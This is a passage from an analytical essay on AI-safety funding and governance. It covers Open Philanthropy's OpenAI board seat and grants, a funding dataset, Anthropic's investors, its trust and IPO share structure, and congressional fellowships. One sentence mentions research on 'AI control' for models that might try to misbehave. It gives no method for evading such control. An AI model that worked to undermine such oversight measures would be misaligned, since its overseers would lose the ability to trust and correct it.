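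When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI listed a board of four: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. Karnofsky therefore had a quarter of the votes at what became the world's best-known AI company, which is a great deal of formal power for $30 million. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reproduces the tax filing for 2020, which lists eight directors, so his share had fallen to an eighth. In 2019, OpenAI had also created a business that could take investors' money, because donations could no longer cover its computing bills. After that, a donor's $10 million a year mattered much less to it. Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother to start Anthropic.

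At the outset, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Moskovitz later described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally share, and observed that it is hard to prove what any one director changes. That is fair, but nobody has publicly traced a single decision to the partnership, the largest purchase of influence in the field's early history. Karnofsky has said that his job is to find ten promising things and accept that nine will fail embarrassingly. That policy suits malaria nets, where failure wastes money, but a failed grant to an AI lab may also have hastened what the donor feared.

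### Building a field

While Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board, his staff were also funding field-building, a slower way to gain influence. Field-building means paying for training, fellowships, forums and new organisations so that more people work on a problem. Open Philanthropy explained in its OpenAI write-up that much of its AI work aimed to create a field and a culture able to respond to many possible futures. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge, told effective altruists much the same in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), and said that senior staff were giving the area a lot of their time.

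Career advice was one of the cheapest ways to build the field. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, told its readers that helping to shape AI might be among the best things they could do for the long-term future. It names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. Arguments from 80,000 Hours and other effective altruists moved millions of dollars and many careers, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. A career adviser has no authority over anyone, but it can change who applies for which jobs ten years later, because people who choose a career at 21 seldom go back and check the reasoning behind it.

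University centres gave AI safety more credibility than bloggers could. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so doctoral students could now work on making AI beneficial under a supervisor who was well known in computer science. The centre also made the topic harder to dismiss as science fiction.

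The biggest of these grants went to policy research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years, nearly twice what OpenAI got, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Officials who need to understand AI chips or Chinese research will read whoever has written something usable about them, and few people outside the companies had time to write it. CSET paid analysts to do so. A grant like this affects whose work officials have at hand when they make decisions, though it doesn't determine what they think.

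Together, the programmes form a career path. A student hears the argument in a university effective-altruism group, reads the career advice, wins a fellowship or training grant to try the work, and then applies to a lab, a think tank or a government office. Each step is voluntary, and the same donor may fund each one. In later years, fellowships extended the path into congressional offices and federal agencies.

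Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before becoming director of strategy at CSET. In September 2021 OpenAI (2021) appointed her to its board, praising her expertise in AI policy, at about the time Karnofsky was leaving. She was still a director when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The 2017 write-up gave Open Philanthropy no right to name Karnofsky's successor, and it would be a mistake to treat Toner as its delegate. Open Philanthropy didn't need a delegate, because by 2021 a lab that wanted a director who knew AI policy and took long-term risk seriously was choosing from a small group of people, many of whom Open Philanthropy had employed or funded.

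People also move from the donor to the labs. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* records, and so has Carlsmith. Because labs pay the most in the field, a donor that trains people for it will end up training them for labs.

### Counting the money

The fullest attempt to count all this is a dataset from July 2026. Its compiler logged 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers, new organisations and closures, and tagged each with a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and a level of confidence. The compiler used scripts to collect some funds' yearly totals and found most of the recent events by searching official and company pages one by one.

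That method makes the number of events a poor measure of activity. The compiler acknowledges that recent years show more events partly because the search covered them more thoroughly. The funding figures are more reliable, but they vary with how they are added up. Open Philanthropy's individual grants come to $176.8 million over the whole period, while its yearly totals come to about $304.5 million. The gap consists largely of grants that nobody has entered individually.

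On the yearly totals, Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety went from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The jump in 2017 looks like a field taking off. Most of it was OpenAI:

$30 million ÷ $43.2 million ≈ 69%

Without that grant the 2017 figure is $13.2 million, about double the year before. The series also counts all three years of the OpenAI money in 2017. If only the first $10 million is counted, the year's total is $23.2 million and OpenAI's share is 43%. It is debatable whether any of the grant belongs under technical safety, since Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Even with these corrections, funding grew to 2021, but later and more steadily than the totals suggest.

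The dataset's categories also cause problems in its series for governance grants, which rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase. CSET alone was due to receive $55 million over those years, so the series evidently leaves out the largest governance grant of the time.

The sources of money changed after 2021. The totals below cover individual grants and government budgets from 2005 to June 2026, grouped by funder.

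| Source | Recorded, in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 176.8 | 23% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 | 19% |
| Other philanthropy | 94.6 | 12% |
| Governments | 339.0 | 44% |
| Companies' joint safety fund | 9.2 | 1% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Nearly all of the government money dates from 2023 or later, and most of it comes from the British state, with about $159 million for its AI safety institute and related research and $74 million from its research agency ARIA. Over the whole period, philanthropists are still ahead of governments, by $415 million to $339 million. The compiler concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023, which may be true of yearly funding. Several of the government entries are budgets that ministers announced, not money already spent. A state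 institute's budget also goes mostly to its own staff and does little for independent charities.

Using Open Philanthropy's yearly totals instead of its individual grants raises its share of all funding from 23% to about a third, and its share of philanthropic funding from 43% to 56%. The field depends much less on a single donor in 2026 than it did in 2017, but an independent nonprofit that this donor turns down will still find it hard to replace the money elsewhere.

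### Living on one donor

Open Philanthropy recognised early that it was risky to supply too much of an organisation's budget. In its OpenAI write-up, it said that it often hesitated to do so. It was comfortable about OpenAI, which had other funding, but added that this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". It therefore had the most leverage over small safety groups that already agreed with it, and the least over OpenAI, whose conduct it most wanted to change.

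A small group's dependence on its funders first affects hiring. A director who relies on successive grants can promise a researcher a job only until the next renewal date, and will prefer people whose work the programme officer already understands. Applicants can see that the same few people advise on grants at several possible employers. These pressures make everyone a little more alike, even if nobody makes a threat.

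It may also make them quieter. Hoffman wrote in 2017 that he had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk and had found nobody willing to defend its original plan as their own opinion. If his sample was fair, many people had private doubts but few published them, at a time when the main donor had just endorsed the lab. Friendship and politeness could explain the silence equally well. There is also evidence against this effect. Ben Garfinkel, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a grantee, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would want the classic arguments for AI risk "much more sussed out" before urging people to switch careers because of them. 80,000 Hours, another grantee, had been urging people to do so. Moskovitz complained that no other foundation has a forum given to "verbosely tearing apart their grants when they smell weakness".

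The effect on research is easier to see, at least where a donor starts something. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $10.7 million the next and $5.3 million in 2023. During that period it developed "AI control", methods for getting safe work out of a model that might be trying to misbehave. Without those grants the approach would probably have taken longer to become a field of its own. Meanwhile, as large language models improved, donors became less interested in MIRI's speciality, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. They may have been right, but a field that depends on one grantmaker has few ways to find out whether that grantmaker was wrong to lose interest in an idea.

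Open Philanthropy's preferences mattered much less where other employers wanted the research. The dataset has only about $1 million in individual grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, although 657 papers on its core methods appeared in 2025. Labs and universities were paying for that work.

The Future Fund, a second large donor set up by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could have eased the problem. It made $18.7 million in named AI-safety grants between February and August 2022, but FTX collapsed that November and some grantees had to give money back. Moskovitz later wrote that existential risk was underfunded, partly because the Future Fund had gone. In the same exchange he said that four people, including him and Tuna, had always made one of the key decisions together, apparently how much should go to such risks.

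He wrote that he disliked having the responsibility and had seriously considered letting the effective-altruism community vote on grants. He gave up on the idea because he could not work out who would get a vote. The movement had no formal membership, and if anyone could join by paying dues, a hostile group could buy enough votes to direct the money to itself. He thought it might be possible to have an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation, while Open Philanthropy kept the formal power. Such a board would give rejected applicants who suspect a grudge somewhere to complain, which would answer one of the better objections to a dominant donor. It would not help people outside the movement, who are also affected by the grants.

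Open Philanthropy's exact share of recent funding is uncertain. For 2024, the grants database lists about $28 million for technical safety, while Open Philanthropy's own figure is about $50 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $24 million that year, so Open Philanthropy supplied between 54% and 68% of their combined total. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, the most in its history, but it has published no total for AI alone. It announced a $40 million call for technical-safety proposals that year, compared with $34.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For 2026, the dataset contains no completed grants from either funder, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plan to give $20 million to $40 million in the autumn.

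Coefficient Giving now runs 14 funds and invites other donors to contribute. Their money would protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, but the same staff would still choose the grants.

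## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's first investors and its trust

Whereas Open Philanthropy had tried to influence a frontier lab by putting a director on its board, Anthropic's founders started their own lab. Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that persuaded many researchers that models would keep improving as they got larger.

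Amodei has since said that the group had its own idea of how to develop such systems carefully, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He now competes with OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. But the timing reflects badly on Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both advised Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI that winter while Karnofsky was still on its board.

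### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay. It expected very capable AI to arrive soon, whoever built it. Some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need access to those models to study them. Such models usually cost more than charities can pay, but a company with a successful product can afford them.

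The founders also hoped to influence other companies. If one leading lab adopts a precaution and still prospers, customers, employees and officials can ask its rivals why they don't do the same. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Governments also listen to people who build the technology, so a careful company can advise them on which rules would work.

Every step of this argument requires more money, better models or closer access to officials. This makes it a business plan for what Ngo calls structural power-seeking, and Anthropic has been fairly open about that. The argument is better than the claim that a competitor would be worse, because it leads to predictions. If it is right, rivals should copy Anthropic's precautions, and Anthropic should turn down money when safety requires it. Since founders can change their minds, somebody should also be able to hold the company to its purpose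 against their wishes.

The weakness is that rivals can copy products as well as precautions, and they have much more reason to copy products.

### Money from Tallinn and Bankman-Fried

In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large round of investment, which raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz. A lead investor negotiates terms that the others usually accept, so Tallinn had a bigger role here than at DeepMind. Leading the round that paid for a new lab's first models seems to conflict with his policy of keeping his stakes small, though he may have thought this lab deserved an exception.

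In April 2022 Anthropic announced a second funding round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. About $500 million of it came from FTX, or 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares apparently came with votes, unlike Bankman-Fried's. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post on the company's charter, quotes a clause that lists the first round's preferred shares separately from a class of "Non-Voting Preferred Stock". Amodei has said that he saw enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting stock.

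FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic without getting a board seat, whereas Open Philanthropy got one at OpenAI with a much smaller grant. Bankman-Fried had almost no formal influence over what Anthropic did, though his money did much to make large-scale work possible. Without it, the founders would have had to start smaller or go earlier to the big technology companies, which might have asked for more in return.

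Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was an Anthropic director until 2024. Within a few years, Open Philanthropy, the community's largest donor, had staff on the boards of two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Future Fund and the sale of FTX's stake

At the same time, Bankman-Fried was giving money away through the FTX Future Fund, which he launched in February 2022 with plans to grant between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who came from Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and William MacAskill advised it. It moved much faster than older foundations. It gave many outside researchers budgets to make their own grants, and by September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

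When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and told grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits he had used for investments and donations.

Anthropic fared much better in the bankruptcy than the charities that had to return gifts, because it had sold shares for its money. It kept the cash, and the bankruptcy estate became its shareholder. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a broker's reconstruction of the company's finances, lists the stake as roughly 8% of Anthropic, sold in 2024 for a reported $884 million. That sum covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, in which the largest buyer was a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The remaining shares sold for about $450 million.

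The sale did not change who controlled Anthropic, because the shares carried no voting rights. But it deprived effective altruism of a future fortune. Even if later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth about $60 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives for the company's stock-market listing. Habryka's warning about conquering more than one can defend fits this case, although the community lost the money through its own donor's fraud.

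### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders, and not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance.

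The founders therefore added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created Class T stock, which only the trust can hold, when it closed its third round of investment in 2023. The stock has no claim on profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a legal account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust electing one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The board later grew to seven, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four.

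Trustees hold no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust has five seats, and the existing trustees fill any vacancy by majority vote. Anthropic used to say they made this choice "in consultation with Anthropic". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, according to the 2026 prospectus, the trustees instead give advance notice to a committee of the board.

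The trustees can advise the company but do not run it. They see reports on a model's dangers and safeguards before the model goes on sale, and they get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But to stop something, they would ordinarily have to persuade the directors or replace them. Defenders of the arrangement call it a backstop that keeps the company to its mission, which is a fair description of the trustees' powers on paper.

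*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. The charter at that time gave stockholders more than one way to do this. One required the support of holders of at least 85% of the voting power, not counting non-voting shares or the trust's own. Amending the charter to change the trust also required the approval of 75% of the board. With three of the five board seats, the directors chosen by the trust could block such an amendment if they voted together.

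That protection had a gap, because the trust was also subject to a separate trust agreement, which stockholders could perhaps change without amending the charter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its own consent. The analyst inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trust could appoint. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as having enormous influence and undisclosed rules.

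Secrecy is a particular problem because Anthropic cites the trust as a reason for outsiders to believe in its good intentions. Outsiders could see who the trustees were but not the conditions for overruling them.

### What the trust has done

The trust's publicly known actions are appointments to Anthropic's board. It elected Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who also worked in the Trump White House, also hold board seats filled by the trust. Nobody has publicly identified a decision by Anthropic's managers that the trust reversed. The trust may have changed some decisions in private, and because it can dismiss directors, it may get what it wants without dismissing any.

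The trust has been slow to fill board seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticised it for not replacing Muehlhauser after he left the board, and defenders replied that a few months was a reasonable time to find the right person. Delay mattered more in 2026, when Kreps resigned in May and the seat was still empty in late October. Her departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director without a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei therefore had the casting vote if the board split evenly, while the company prepared its largest decision about its control since it created the trust.

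The trustees have also changed. The first five all had links to effective altruism or its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell had recommended. Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy, Christiano had advised it, and Jason Matheny had founded CSET with its money. By October 2026 only Shah remained. The other trustees by then were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

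Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This should reassure critics who think effective altruists secretly run Anthropic, but it is less welcome for anyone who hoped the trustees would recognise a dangerous model and know enough to argue with the engineers about it.

### What changed with the listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The public offering and a private sale to seven companies raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control almost completely. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes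 how each class works.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
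| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts 847 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth of it. They still hold a majority of the votes on general matters, and will keep it even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters.

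The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of these directors, and outside investors with voting preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The founders can now choose all three. The listing therefore removed outside investors' one guaranteed seat but left the trust with its four.

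But if the trust wants to appoint one of the four, a "designated" director, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, adds that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's hold on the board makes it a "controlled company".

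The condition would matter if the trust and the founders disagreed. Each could count on three directors, so the seventh would decide. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is probably right about a dispute over the seventh seat, though the trust still proposes the candidate, and a director already in place may side with whichever side they find more convincing.

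It is odd that the trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, while employees, whose savings may be mostly Anthropic stock, decide whether the trustees can have the director they want. But the staff know the company well, and many joined because they cared about safety. They might be harder on a reckless founder than outsiders would be.

If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their control ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust's stock would continue with no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

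Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. People who buy such shares know the terms, and Anthropic told its own buyers plainly that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. Their consent makes the arrangement legitimate towards shareholders, but does much less to legitimise it towards everyone else whom Anthropic says its technology might harm.

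Anthropic's seven founders have less freedom than the five men in Altman's 2015 proposal would have had, because a separate body elects most of the company's board. But the founders have a company that builds some of the world's most capable models, which the five men never got.

### Has the theory worked?

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced industry norms is its safety policy. In September 2023 it published rules that tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, when many AI companies also made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic was not the only cause, since outside researchers had been promoting the idea and governments were pressing for similar measures, but going first probably made it easier for the other companies to follow.

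There is also good evidence that Anthropic sometimes turns business down. It had a working version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back because it did not want to speed up the AI race. It may have lost the early lead in a huge market as a result. Amodei has said that Anthropic later gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence, because the policy also hurt Chinese competitors.

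In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded with sanctions under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts. In August a federal court in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Few firms preparing a share sale would choose such a dispute with their own government.

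All of these refusals came from the company's leaders. They are evidence that the founders will give up money for a principle, which matters because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. But the refusals don't show that anyone could make the founders do so against their will.

The safety policy counts against the theory on that question. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. The trust did not preserve the commitment, whether the trustees agreed with the change or objected in vain.

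Anthropic answered that stopping would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but treats other steps to slow frontier development as a matter for the whole industry. This reply is reasonable in itself, and many safety advocates who distrust Anthropic also want rules that bind everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with the founders' argument that a careful company would change what its rivals did, because Anthropic now says that its rivals limit how careful it can be.

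Competition has become fiercer, partly because of Anthropic. **What could be more topical on the EAF**, a critique from within effective altruism, accuses the company of going from being cautious about advancing the frontier to advancing it, without admitting the change in policy. The post also finds no clear rule for when Anthropic would halt. OpenAI and Google would have competed hard without Anthropic, but a third strong company gives both another reason to hurry, especially in software, where Anthropic's coding product was widely thought to be the best.

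The company's plans for its own research are harder to defend on the founders' original terms. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Fear of such a loop started the field of AI safety. Anthropic would reply with its founding argument, that someone will do it anyway and it had better be someone careful.

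Investors and suppliers also have far more at stake than Tallinn did in 2021. The final prospectus lists roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that there is no sign suppliers have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

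On paper, Anthropic is better protected from its shareholders than almost any other company of its size, but it is much less protected from the pressure of its financial commitments. A long pause would cut revenue while payments to suppliers continued. Suppliers can sue over unpaid invoices, whereas the board can vote to amend a safety policy. The $117 billion from the listing would cover more than a year of these payments, which gives the founders some room to stop if they want to.

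It is still unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements to defer to the board on that decision. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left because they wanted to be more careful, now has a safety committee with explicit authority to halt a release, under an agreement with California's attorney general. Frazier called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

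## 2022 to 2026: Fellows, think tanks and safety institutes in government

A government can make rules for every lab, including labs that care little about safety. But in 2022 few people in the US Congress knew enough about AI to write such rules. Congress had closed its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the 1990s. The office had produced some 750 reports over 23 years, and by the end it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. After it closed, lawmakers' staff relied more on lobbyists, companies and outside groups to answer their questions. Anyone willing to pay an expert's salary could therefore place that expert in a congressional office that badly wanted one. Donors worried about AI risk did this, as did AI companies.

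### The Horizon fellowship

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a Washington fellowship in AI and biotechnology policy. It believed US policy would shape both technologies, and it wanted people interested in its priorities to try working in government. It told applicants that fellows in Congress would help with hearings, brief members and take part in "drafting legislation".

The founding grant, in January 2022, was $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, although some of the money went to host organisations and running costs. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, ten of the fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Later that year the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit, took over the programme. Its staff had begun the work as consultants to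 Open Philanthropy.

Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It wants people who know their technology and does not require policy experience. From January to March, new fellows train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, and then meet specialists over a weekend in Washington. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews. Most receive several offers. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries for the 2027 intake of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Horizon pays the salaries, and the host organisation directs the fellows' work.

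A congressional office therefore gets an expert for up to two years at no cost to its budget. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar programme for 50 years, and 100 offices wanted one of its 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

Horizon's later money came from more donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. But $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals in technology, so the filings don't identify some of the original donors.

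Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, put the share at 100% when fewer fellows had finished. Both organisations want the programme to look good, but the claim is plausible, since Horizon recruits people who want such careers. If it is right, most of the fellowship's influence comes after Horizon stops paying the fellows, when they have years of decisions to make as ordinary officials.

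### The rules for staff on outside salaries

Federal agencies can borrow people from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A nonprofit must first show that one of its main functions is providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment can initially last up to two years under federal regulations (eCFR). *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, an older official guidance document, says that federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed person.

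Press accounts cite the same Act for placements in Congress, but each chamber also has its own rules. A senator may host fellows only if the programme mainly serves to educate them rather than to get the office's work done. The senator decides whether it meets that test, as the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) explains. An office that recruits an AI specialist because nobody else there understands AI seems unlikely to pass, yet Congress has tolerated such arrangements for decades.

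Conflict-of-interest rules bar Senate fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and bar House fellows from work that benefits their sponsor even indirectly. Enforcement was poor when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that itself sponsors congressional fellows, last checked. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared Senate records with a list of 230 AAAS placements from 2008 to 2018 and found that only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms. The House required no such reports.

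Even a complete form could mislead, because the Senate asks who pays the fellow but not where the payer got the money. A Horizon fellow could therefore correctly name Horizon without mentioning Good Ventures.

### Politico's October 2023 investigation

These arrangements received little attention until October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that worked on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and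 the Senate Commerce Committee.

Tim Stretton of POGO called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics argued that if Congress required licences, established labs could afford them but newcomers could not. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy.

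Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He also disputed that licensing would favour the big labs, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would add costs for OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller firms that built less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth $500 million, to his charity (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected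 nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026).

Zwetsloot's denial about screening is only partly convincing. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity, and people can be interested in a risk without believing it is real. But someone who chooses to spend a year on catastrophic risk will usually believe that it is.

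Stretton's claim that the "AI industry" was inserting staff into Congress is also too strong when applied to Horizon, whose main donor feared the technology before he owned a share in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, made a better objection. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a separate foundation. Even if nobody involved wants to make money, voters can reasonably want to know when a donor with strong views on AI policy is paying the person who briefs their senator on it.

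Bordelon could show that fellows worked near the people writing bills, but not which clauses the fellows had written. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

### Fellows funded by AI companies

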